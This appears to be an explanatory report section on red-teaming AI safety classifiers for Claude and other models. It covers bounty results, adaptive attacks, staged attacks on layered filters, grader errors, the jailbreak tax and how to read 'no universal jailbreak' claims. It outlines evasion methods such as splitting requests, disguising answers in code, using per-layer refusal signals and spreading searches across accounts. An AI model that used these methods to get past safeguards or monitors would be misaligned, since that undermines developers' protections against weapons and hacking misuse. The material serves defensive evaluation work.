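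An answer qualified if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports had qualifying answers to all ten questions, although nine had more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report had more than five.

Many of the best reports exploited the grading more than the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others drew out very long answers that scored points because of their length. These successes probably overstate what an attacker would have gained. But an answer needed only half the detail to earn payment, so participants had little reason to look for anything stronger.

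A mistake in the software around the classifier caused what looked like a universal jailbreak in one report. The system could still send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A red team that tests a classifier only in the laboratory would miss a fault like this.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In automated tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, it blocked more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

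These results come from two versions of the filter, so they don't show that a single filter survived thousands of hours of attack while refusing little traffic. People attacked the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic. The later version refused far less but faced only automated tests. Applied to the wider range of weapons the prototype covered, the improved method would have refused about 1.74% of traffic.

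The researchers also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with different safeguards in place. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. The first figure is low because participants had often changed the questions so much that even the model with no safeguards didn't answer the original ones. The classifiers provided nearly all the protection against these attacks.

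### The public challenge

Anthropic later let the public test a set of classifiers with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, and four of them did so on all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

A technique that had worked on most of the questions did not automatically work on the rest. Even after seven successes, answering the last question took at least three more hours. Participants also learned from the grader whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker without expert knowledge would struggle to judge.

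Anthropic reports that jailbroken answers were less detailed than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions. On the sixth, for example, the successful answers scored 6.0 for detail and the unguarded model scored 9.6. The exception was the second question, where the successful answers scored 4.8 and the unguarded model scored 4.4. Participants usually moved on once they had passed a question, so the scores may understate the detail they could have obtained.

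Anthropic also did not put these classifiers into its products. It wanted fewer false positives there and used smaller classifiers, which it acknowledged might be easier to break.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from two weaknesses that further testing had found in the older design. An attacker could get past the input classifier by scattering pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and having the model reassemble them. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer. If the bakery's bot calls flour "snow" and salt "stars", for example, an output classifier might mistake the recipe for a poem.

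Disguises like these can make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. Worryingly, the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

An exchange classifier can recognise the poem as a recipe because it also reads the customer's request. It needed 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues put a small classifier in front of it. The small one reads everything and passes on only the suspicious conversations, about a tenth of the traffic. Its threshold for flagging a conversation can be low, because a false alarm at this stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

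In the final version, a probe replaces the small classifier. For each token, the probe calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of the model's activations, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. In one example, this calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with eight billion for even a small separate language model.

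Training can raise a probe's score before a conversation turns harmful. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chat about baking, and only one goes on to the secret recipe. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 0.5 during the chat, because half the conversations that begin this way are labelled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues give most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe can score the chat as harmless and react when the recipe starts. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word doesn't end a reply.

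The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of both scores to decide whether to block. The table compares the designs. A serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious breaks | Ordinary requests refused |
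|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and easy to measure, but the gain in security is less certain because serious breaks were so rare. If the exchange classifier were no better than the older pair, we would expect about four breaks in 226,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The three newer designs together had eight breaks in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence of an improvement. However, the guarded models, questions and payments varied between tests.

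Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Most of that drop probably didn't come from the new design, because the Cunningham team's version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

The final system faced about 1,736 hours of attacks, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. That is a strong result for a bounty programme, but such programmes don't always attract the strongest attackers. Participants had found no technique that got the version with the small classifier to answer all eight questions, yet experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

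### Misses and false positives

A filter that wrongly flags well below 1% of harmless requests can still flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The filter would flag 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones.

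| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 99 | 1 |
| 9,999,900 harmless requests | About 50,000 | About 9,950,000 |

Only about one in 500 flagged requests is harmful, so a company that banned everyone whose request was flagged would ban hundreds of innocent people for each attacker.

A second filter that reads only the flagged requests can reduce false positives. If it catches 99% of the harmful requests it reads and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, false positives fall from 50,000 to 1,000, while expected misses rise from one to about two. Changing a single filter's threshold involves the same trade-off, since a stricter setting catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

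The 99% in this example also holds only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. An attacker who discovers what kinds of requests make up the missed 1% can keep sending them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company chose between these errors for Claude Fable 5. Requests about hacking range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, and the classifier can't place each one exactly, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, the classifier can misjudge a harmful request slightly and still block it. Similarly, the bakery could have its bot refuse to discuss any bread made with a sourdough starter.

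Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A minor jailbreak may then unlock only requests inside the margin, whereas a more serious one reaches the harmful requests beyond it. Anthropic rated every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor, including the one that led to that month's suspension. It then retrained the classifier to block the reported technique, which it says now fails in over 99% of cases. However, the new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

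A developer can reduce false positives without simply accepting more misses. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. It later rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of diverted biology requests fell by about 85%. A similar fall in the worked example would cut the false positives from 50,000 to 7,500.

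Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives a figure only for the reduction in diverted requests, so it's hard to tell whether the new classifier misses such requests as rarely as the old one did. Fable 5 continued to divert questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so many professional biologists still couldn't use it for their work.

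People blocked in this way get a weaker product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of practical tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for tasks its safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much diversion lowers the pass rate.

### Attackers who know the defence

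If the bakery trains its filter to block the ten tricks customers used last year, then tests it with the same ten, the filter will get a perfect score, but the bakery will learn almost nothing about what customers will try next year. This kind of test uses a static attack, which doesn't change in response to the target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the particular defence and keeps changing the approach until something works.

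Security engineers normally assume that attackers know how a defence works. Designs leak, companies publish them, and attackers can infer a lot from which requests get through. Attackers can also choose their method after the defender has committed to a design.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used programs that revised their attacks after each result. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

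| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
| Hidden checks for signs that outside text has taken control | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON, every case tested for Data Sentinel |

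For example, the reported success rate of a standard set of attacks against MetaSecAlign was 2%, and the adaptive search raised this to 96%. MELON depends on a hidden second run of the model. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time when the attacking program was given no information about the second run, and 95% of the time when it was given a full description.

The results for GPT-5 Mini show how misleading a static test can be. The standard attacks never worked on it, even with no added defence, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. A developer could have added a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini, measured a 0% success rate for the standard attacks and wrongly concluded that the filter had blocked them.

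Some filters also made the assistant much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a filter, but only 39% with PIGuard, the filter that resisted the search best. Extra instructions in the prompt usually didn't interfere much with the assistant's work, but they gave little protection.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares hundreds of people with one run of a program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A red team with a few ordinary testers shouldn't expect to match the whole group.

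These findings are very good evidence against trusting a near-zero score from a static test, but weaker evidence about the filters around the leading chat products. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were not among the 12 defences, and ten of the 12 dealt mainly with prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Three of the four filters were small classifiers, much less capable than the language models Anthropic uses as filters.

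The attackers also had advantages that the public usually lacks. The search received each filter's confidence score, which showed when a failed attempt had come close. The researchers allowed themselves a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They also tested most defences separately, without the account checks that a company might add. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

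### Layers that fail together

Combining filters helps most when they make different mistakes. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% still get through, and the second filter adds only computing costs and false positives.

Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that a probe and a separate classifier make different mistakes. The probe's scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely with a classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. However, the researchers used a fixed collection of old attacks, and an adaptive attacker would look for an input that fools both the probe and the classifier.

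In *STACK*, a study from FAR.AI, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a complete layered system by protecting Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-14B with an input classifier and an output classifier, then attacked it. They first tried PAP, the persuasion attack, with up to 40 rewrites of each request, but got no harmful answers to the *ClearHarm* questions. They then developed an attack on each layer in turn and combined the attacks, which succeeded on 71% of the questions.

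The staged attack worked because the attacker could tell which layer had blocked each attempt. Suppose a storeroom has three locks, each opened by only one of 1,000 keys. A burglar may have to try a billion combinations if the door gives no sign until all three keys are right, but needs at most 3,000 tries if each lock clicks when its own key is right. Real filters are less predictable than locks, but knowing which one blocked an attempt still lets an attacker work on them one at a time.

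McKenzie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's programming interface revealed which component had blocked a request, and that an attacker could work this out for GPT-5 from indirect signs. They also found weaknesses in both systems by attacking the components separately. They recommend making all refusals look alike and running every check even after one has flagged the request, so that the speed of the refusal doesn't reveal which one it was.

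Honest users, however, want to know why a product has refused. Anthropic's safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop other advanced AI models were at first invisible to users. Fortune (2026) reports that the company later decided to make them visible and apologised for making the wrong trade-off. The company also warned of more false positives while it refined the safeguards. One compromise is to tell users that a safeguard was triggered without revealing which one.

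McKenzie and colleagues also tried an attack that didn't need this information. They developed it on a different set of filters and then used it on the target, where it succeeded on 33% of the questions. This suggests that filters from different developers can share weaknesses, which is a reason to train them on private data. However, the researchers chose the best candidates by checking them against the target's individual components, so an attacker with no access would not get quite the same result.

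The test helped the defenders by allowing the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than would be acceptable in most products. But the models were small and the output classifier read an answer only once it was complete, which helped the attackers. McKenzie and colleagues say their transferred attack would not work against a classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does. The 71% is also the best result from four versions of the staged attack.

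McKenzie and colleagues hid the request from their output classifier so that text designed to fool the input classifier couldn't fool both. Cunningham and colleagues let their classifier read the request with the response so that it could understand disguised answers. Their lower rate of serious breaks slightly favours reading both, but a red team should test whether one piece of text can defeat the input classifier and the one that reads the whole exchange.

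### Monitoring across requests and accounts

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated search can defeat leading classifiers, but that it generates a large number of flagged queries along the way. If a system evaluates each request separately, the attacker can simply try again after every block. Tracking blocked requests over time can expose the search before it succeeds.

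Repeated flags also make false positives easier to handle, because a single flag is weak evidence of misuse but hundreds are hard to explain as chance. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 ordinary requests a month would get a flag about once every two months, while someone running an automated search might get hundreds in a day.

Repeated flags from one account aren't always evidence of an attack. A toxicologist's questions cover similar topics, so a filter that wrongly flags one will probably flag many. A company's account may also carry messages from thousands of customers, and banning it would cut them all off because of one person. The monitor therefore has to look at what the requests contain and how they change, since a program searching for a jailbreak tends to send many versions of the same question, while a toxicologist asks different ones.

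Checks made after a conversation ends don't have to be fast, because no user is waiting for a reply. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers at that stage. It planned to run them on its bounty programme too, to see how many successful attackers they detect.

An attacker can respond by using more accounts. If a search produces 10,000 flags, spreading it over 500 accounts leaves only 20 on each. The company then has to connect the accounts, perhaps through shared payment details or nearly identical prompts. Creating hundreds of accounts takes money and effort, but a criminal group or a government may be able to afford it.

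Monitoring is much less useful against attacks developed elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues point out that their transferred attack needed only 40 attempts per question on the target system, because they did the search on filters they controlled. Once a technique works reliably, it may trigger few flags. Monitoring is most likely to catch attackers during the search, before they have a finished method to use or sell.

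Most of the red-team results above don't reflect the effect of account bans, because participants could continue after being blocked many times. A more realistic exercise would give attackers ordinary accounts, enforce the usual bans and record how far they get before losing access.

### What imperfect filters can still achieve

The developers' case for layered filters holds even if some attacks succeed. The filters have made attacks require much more effort, and many people who would copy a jailbreak from a website won't spend days inventing one.

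A filter can also help detect an attacker it fails to block. Anthropic assumes that someone trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If each of 50 requests had an independent 5% chance of alerting the company, the chance of at least one alert would be about 92%. Real requests aren't independent, since a method that hides one request may also hide the rest, but a long project gives the defender more chances to notice the attacker.

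Anthropic estimated in May 2025 that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available against its protected models on no more than about one day in every five to ten. The forecast depended on finding and fixing these jailbreaks quickly. The company is less confident about threats where a little help would be enough.

The protection also weakens when attackers share their work. However, a copied technique may still need adjusting for new questions, which gives the defender some time to find and block it.

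## Measuring the result

The accuracy of an attack's reported success rate depends on the grader, the person or program that decides which answers count as successful attacks. Suppose a red team reports that its attack got the secret sourdough recipe out of the bakery's bot in 60 of 100 attempts. One of the 60 answers begins "Of course!" and discusses sourdough for two pages without giving any quantities. Another gives exact quantities for a sponge cake. One of the 40 recorded failures apologises and declines to share the recipe, but then includes it.

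Programs do most of the grading, because a large test can produce hundreds of thousands of answers. The simplest graders search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count any reply without one as a successful attack. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples, or ordinary chat models prompted to grade.

### How graders go wrong

Early papers on jailbreaks often reported success rates near 100%. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) found that existing automated graders rated jailbreaks as much more effective than people did. They built a grader, StrongREJECT, that scores how much useful information an answer gives. They also found that jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals tend to make it less capable, so a model may comply with a request and still give a useless answer.

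Graders can also miss successful jailbreaks. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave four graders the same 596 answers, each already labelled by three people. By majority vote, these people judged about 45% of the answers harmful. The table shows the share that each grader called harmful, calculated from Gao's other figures.

| Grader | Answers it called harmful | How many of those were harmful | Harmful answers it caught |
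|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (chat model) | 36% | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (chat model) | 8% | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (chat model) | 3% | 88.9% | 5.9% |

If these answers had all come from one test, the attack success rate could have ranged from 3% to 53%, depending on the grader. The three chat models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger models with better instructions would probably miss less.

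The chat models also gave too much weight to how an answer began. When Gao put a refusal before harmful text that the models had graded correctly, they relabelled it "harmless" in 39% to 88% of cases. The classifier did so in only 0.4%. But with access to the classifier's parameters, Gao found strings of characters that made it grade wrongly in 21 of 30 cases.

Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the grader's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right. This removes the false successes but doesn't add back the real ones that the grader missed. To do both, a team can use

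true rate = reported rate × precision ÷ recall

where recall is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches. For Qwen2.5-7B, this turns 8.4% back into 45%. The correction works only if the team has measured precision and recall on answers like the ones in its test, and a small error in a very low recall makes a large difference to the result.

A bad grader can change which model looks weaker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example from earlier research, in which a grader with fixed rules put the success rate of one attack at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT grader put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Two recently released graders also gave different success rates in tests for *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-message jailbreaks. Their results differed by about 30% on each of two small models.

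False successes inflate results most for attacks that make many attempts. Suppose the bakery's bot never reveals the recipe, but the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies. An attacker who sends 5,000 messages then has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one flagged reply, which a team that stops at the first flag will record as a success.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found this problem in real tests. They ran five attacks on four open-weight models, used a version of StrongREJECT to pick out answers that looked harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. In one comparison, the attack that repeatedly tries random variations of a request looked strongest before they corrected for false successes and weakest afterwards. Hughes and colleagues' results for this kind of attack are less exposed to the problem because people reviewed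 every answer the grader flagged.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other graders on a sample in which half the answers were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the graders did only slightly better. However, the sample contained only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, which left out the plain refusals that almost any grader recognises. The "coin flip" in the title therefore applies to difficult cases, not to everything a model writes. When an attack rarely works, those difficult cases can make up most of its apparent successes.

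Using several graders didn't solve the problem, because on some requests the four graders agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Franco's results for the Claude models therefore call for some caution, since they relied on four out of five models agreeing that an answer was harmful. Collecting several flagged answers for each request, instead of stopping at the first, made the results more reliable.

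### Checking graders against people

A team checks a grader by having people label a sample of answers from its own test without seeing the grader's verdicts. It should then report false successes and missed successes separately, because overall agreement can be misleading. If 95 of 100 answers are plain refusals and the other five are harmful, a grader that labels every answer harmless will match the human labels 95% of the time while missing every successful jailbreak.

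Timm and colleagues checked the grader behind FAR.AI's leaderboard this way. The grader used GPT-5.4 Mini to score each answer for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contained, and an answer had to pass all three tests. Five red-teamers labelled 600 answers, and a second person labelled a fifth of them again. The two sets of human labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

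κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would make two people agree half the time, a kappa of 0.80 means that they agreed 90% of the time.

The grader's verdicts differed from people's on 84 answers. Reviewers rechecked these without knowing which verdict was the grader's, and agreed with the grader's on 18. This raised the agreement between the grader and people from 86% to 89%. The new figure is probably slightly too high, because nobody rechecked the answers on which the grader and the person agreed, where both could have been wrong.

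After this review, the grader's false-positive rate was 2.3%, but it had missed 23.6% of the real successes, including 33% in biology and 11% in hacking. These misses can hide a universal jailbreak, which in this test had to work on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. If the grader missed a third of biological successes at random, a technique that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and wouldn't count. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the same grader recognised ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Still, finding none for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence that none exist than it appears.

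Human labels have problems too. Gao had two people check 80 harmful answers that graders had wrongly passed, and in two cases a refusal at the start misled one of the people as well. Labellers also follow different rules. Schwinn and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Timm and colleagues required enough specific detail for an expert to check, but their labellers were not experts in the subjects and did not check the details themselves. Labels made under either rule can show that the model tried to give harmful instructions, but not whether those instructions would work.

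### Whether jailbroken answers are useful

Testing whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work is dangerous, and judging them without testing them takes rare expertise. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers.

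Researchers testing Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on the refusals Anthropic had trained into the model. They reworded school mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs, and the model refused 92.8% of them. Because the rewording might have made the problems harder, they also wrote versions about unicorns and other harmless but odd subjects, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

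The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses when jailbroken:

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy is the share of correct answers among only the questions that the model answered after a jailbreak. If a model normally solves 90% of problems, but solves 45% of those it answers after a jailbreak, its accuracy has fallen by half, so the jailbreak tax is 50%.

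The tax varied widely among the eight attacks. Attacks that used another model to rewrite the prompt reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while many-shot jailbreaking had almost no tax. Attacks with similar success rates could have very different taxes, so a team that counted only refusals would have missed the difference.

A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported much smaller losses on stronger models. The Anthropic researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty hunters and professional red-teamers. The table shows average accuracy for the weakest model and for the strongest, which ran at its maximum reasoning setting.

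| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DNA cloning | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Most of Opus's loss came from the cloning problems, and it lost about 3.5% on the other four tests.

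The stronger models lost less accuracy partly because they were better at reading disguised text. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 put the question in some kind of code. A model that can't decode the question can't answer it, and in transcripts from three of the models, decoding the question successfully was closely related to getting the answer right.

The 2025 and 2026 results conflict less than they seem to. Nikolić and colleagues used older models, and their largest losses came from attacks in which a second model rewrote the prompt, which can garble the question. Zhu and colleagues mostly used fixed templates that left the question intact once decoded. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. Any of these differences could have made the losses smaller in the second study. The comparison between Haiku and Opus is better evidence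 that stronger models lose less, because both faced the same jailbreaks and questions.

Multiple-choice questions make the losses look smaller than they are, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. The biosecurity questions have four options, so guessing gets 25% right. Haiku lost 33% of its total accuracy on these questions, but 47% of its accuracy above the guessing level. The same correction raises Opus's loss only from 2.3% to 3.2%.

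Longer tasks may be harder for a jailbroken model. In a preliminary test, an Opus 4.6 variant without refusal training carried out biology research tasks with tools, and nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average. The coded attacks were meant to keep the model writing in encoded text that a monitor couldn't read, but it often went back to plain text. The 40% therefore reflects poorly executed versions of these attacks, and a skilled attacker's jailbreaks might reduce the score less.

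An average over 28 jailbreaks is also a poor measure of the attacks that matter most, since most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Boundary point jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, evaded those classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy on the harmless test questions by less than 5%.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less useful. Their study covers only Claude models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. But Anthropic had an interest in finding that jailbroken answers are poor, which makes the opposite result more credible. Even the 2025 study found some attacks that barely reduced a model's usefulness, and an attacker can choose those.

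### What each unit leaves out

Red teams report results as success rates, expert hours, dollars or numbers of flagged queries, and two models can rank differently depending on the unit.

An attack success rate depends on whether a red team counts attempts or requests. Suppose the team makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 5%. The share of requests that succeeded at least once could be as low as 5%, if five requests succeeded every time, or as high as 50%, if 50 requests succeeded once each. Neither figure includes the effort of finding the attack.

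Expert hours measure that effort, but they depend on who is working and what they already know. They also leave out computing, and an attack can use a great deal of it while taking little of an expert's time. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how journalists watched four of the institute's experts in May 2026 try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. After the chatbot refused, the experts had a program send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually complied.

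The dollar cost of an attack covers the computing, but it changes for reasons unrelated to security. FAR.AI's estimates multiply the price of a query by the number of queries, so if a developer doubled its prices, its model would seem twice as hard to break. If the price of running models fell, the estimates would fall too. The estimates also leave out wages.

The number of queries flagged before an attacker succeeds measures how visible the attacker is. This is probably the most useful unit for a company that monitors accounts, but a low number can mean either that the attacker found a jailbreak quickly or that the filter missed a long search. The company can also raise the number by making its filter stricter, and the count leaves out any searching the attacker did on other filters.

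A report is much harder to misread when it gives several units for the same attack, such as expert hours, dollars and monitoring flags. A jailbreak that took six expert hours, $200 of queries and 30 flags is a problem for a company that relies on bans. One that took ten minutes of expert time, $20,000 and 100,000 flags is too expensive for most individuals, and monitoring should catch it.

### The institute's record

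The choice of unit matters a great deal when comparing models' safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute tested two models released six months apart. Jailbreaking the earlier one for biological misuse took ten minutes, while the later one took more than seven hours. The finished attacks worked about equally well, so attack success rates would have shown almost no difference between the models. The later model was much better protected against someone who had to invent an attack, but until its developer fixed the weakness, it was about as vulnerable as the earlier one to someone who obtained the finished attack.

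The team ran one search per model, so luck may explain part of the gap. The seven hours also include time spent inventing a technique that the team could reuse on another model with the same weakness.

In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the institute had still found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini, and that it had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

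The fall from seven hours to six does not show that safeguards had stopped improving. The later requests concerned hacking, whereas the earlier ones concerned biology, where companies had invested more in safeguards by 2025. The attackers had also had more time to improve their tools, which Davies says they do whenever defences improve, so a similar number of hours could mean that both sides improved at the same rate. "Major safety gaps" is the newspaper's phrase, and it may cover weaknesses that fall short of a universal jailbreak.

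### What finding nothing shows

Suppose the bakery's storeroom has a lock with an eight-digit code, so there are 100 million possible codes, and the lock may accept more than one. A tester tries 1,000 codes at random and none of them works. If a share *p* of all codes opens the door, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of codes open the door. (Dividing three by the number of trials gives about the same limit.) With 100 million possible codes, the result is compatible with any number of working codes from zero to about 300,000. If the tester ran ten times as many trials and still found no working code, the upper limit would be about 30,000.

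In FAR.AI's leaderboard test, Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations from more than 100 million and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This result puts the share of combinations that are universal jailbreaks below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, but only under certain assumptions.

The sample has to represent the whole set of combinations. FAR.AI spread its sample evenly over the 23 blocks that carry the request and chose the other blocks at random. The limit therefore applies to the share among combinations drawn that way, which may differ somewhat from the share among all 100 million. The trials also have to be independent, because a thousand versions of one trick would reveal little more than a single version.

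The limit also depends on what share of successful attacks the grader detects. If it detected only three quarters of them, the limit would rise from 0.3% to 0.4%. Nobody knows this share for the best-defended models. FAR.AI's reviewers found no real successes among 200 labelled answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so they could not calculate how many successes the grader misses on such models.

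Even if all these assumptions hold, we can infer very little from the limit about a skilled attacker. A former employee who remembers the storeroom code will open the door on the first try, however rare working codes are. A jailbreaker has similar advantages, such as knowing which techniques tend to work together and learning from each refusal. For example, FAR.AI's red-teamer found universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro far more often than random search did.

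The same red-teamer's 500 combinations also failed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence of security than 500 random failures would be, but no formula can turn it into a limit, because the combinations reflect one person's habits. The red-teamer was also limited to FAR.AI's fixed set of blocks, and the 100 million combinations don't include techniques from outside that set.

### Reading a claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak

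Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, from June 2026, makes a stronger claim than FAR.AI's. In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own teams spent a combined thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. According to the company, none had yet found a universal jailbreak, which the statement defines as a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The testers could adapt their attacks, so the weakness of random search doesn't apply.

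This is consistent with the institute's statement that it had broken every system it had tested, which dates from December 2025, before Fable 5. The institute also defines a universal jailbreak differently, and the 2025 comparison concerned biology. But the institute was among the testers, so by Anthropic's account it had not broken Fable 5's hacking safeguards by June 2026. It had needed only hours to break earlier models, so this probably reflects a real improvement.

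The size of the improvement is harder to determine. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, 3,000 hours without one would mean, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about one per 1,000 hours. A well-funded group could pay for 1,000 hours of work. The rate also isn't constant, because people learn as they go. One team that works on a model for 1,000 hours may find something that 100 teams would miss in ten hours each. Anthropic's statement gives only the total hours, so readers can't tell how long the strongest team worked.

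Anthropic says that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 eventually, and that it aimed to make such jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to detect their use quickly. A long search without success supports the claim about expense, but it can't show how quickly the company would detect a jailbreak in use. Testing that would require using a working jailbreak on the live product and recording how long the company took to notice.

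## Reporting, repairing and testing again

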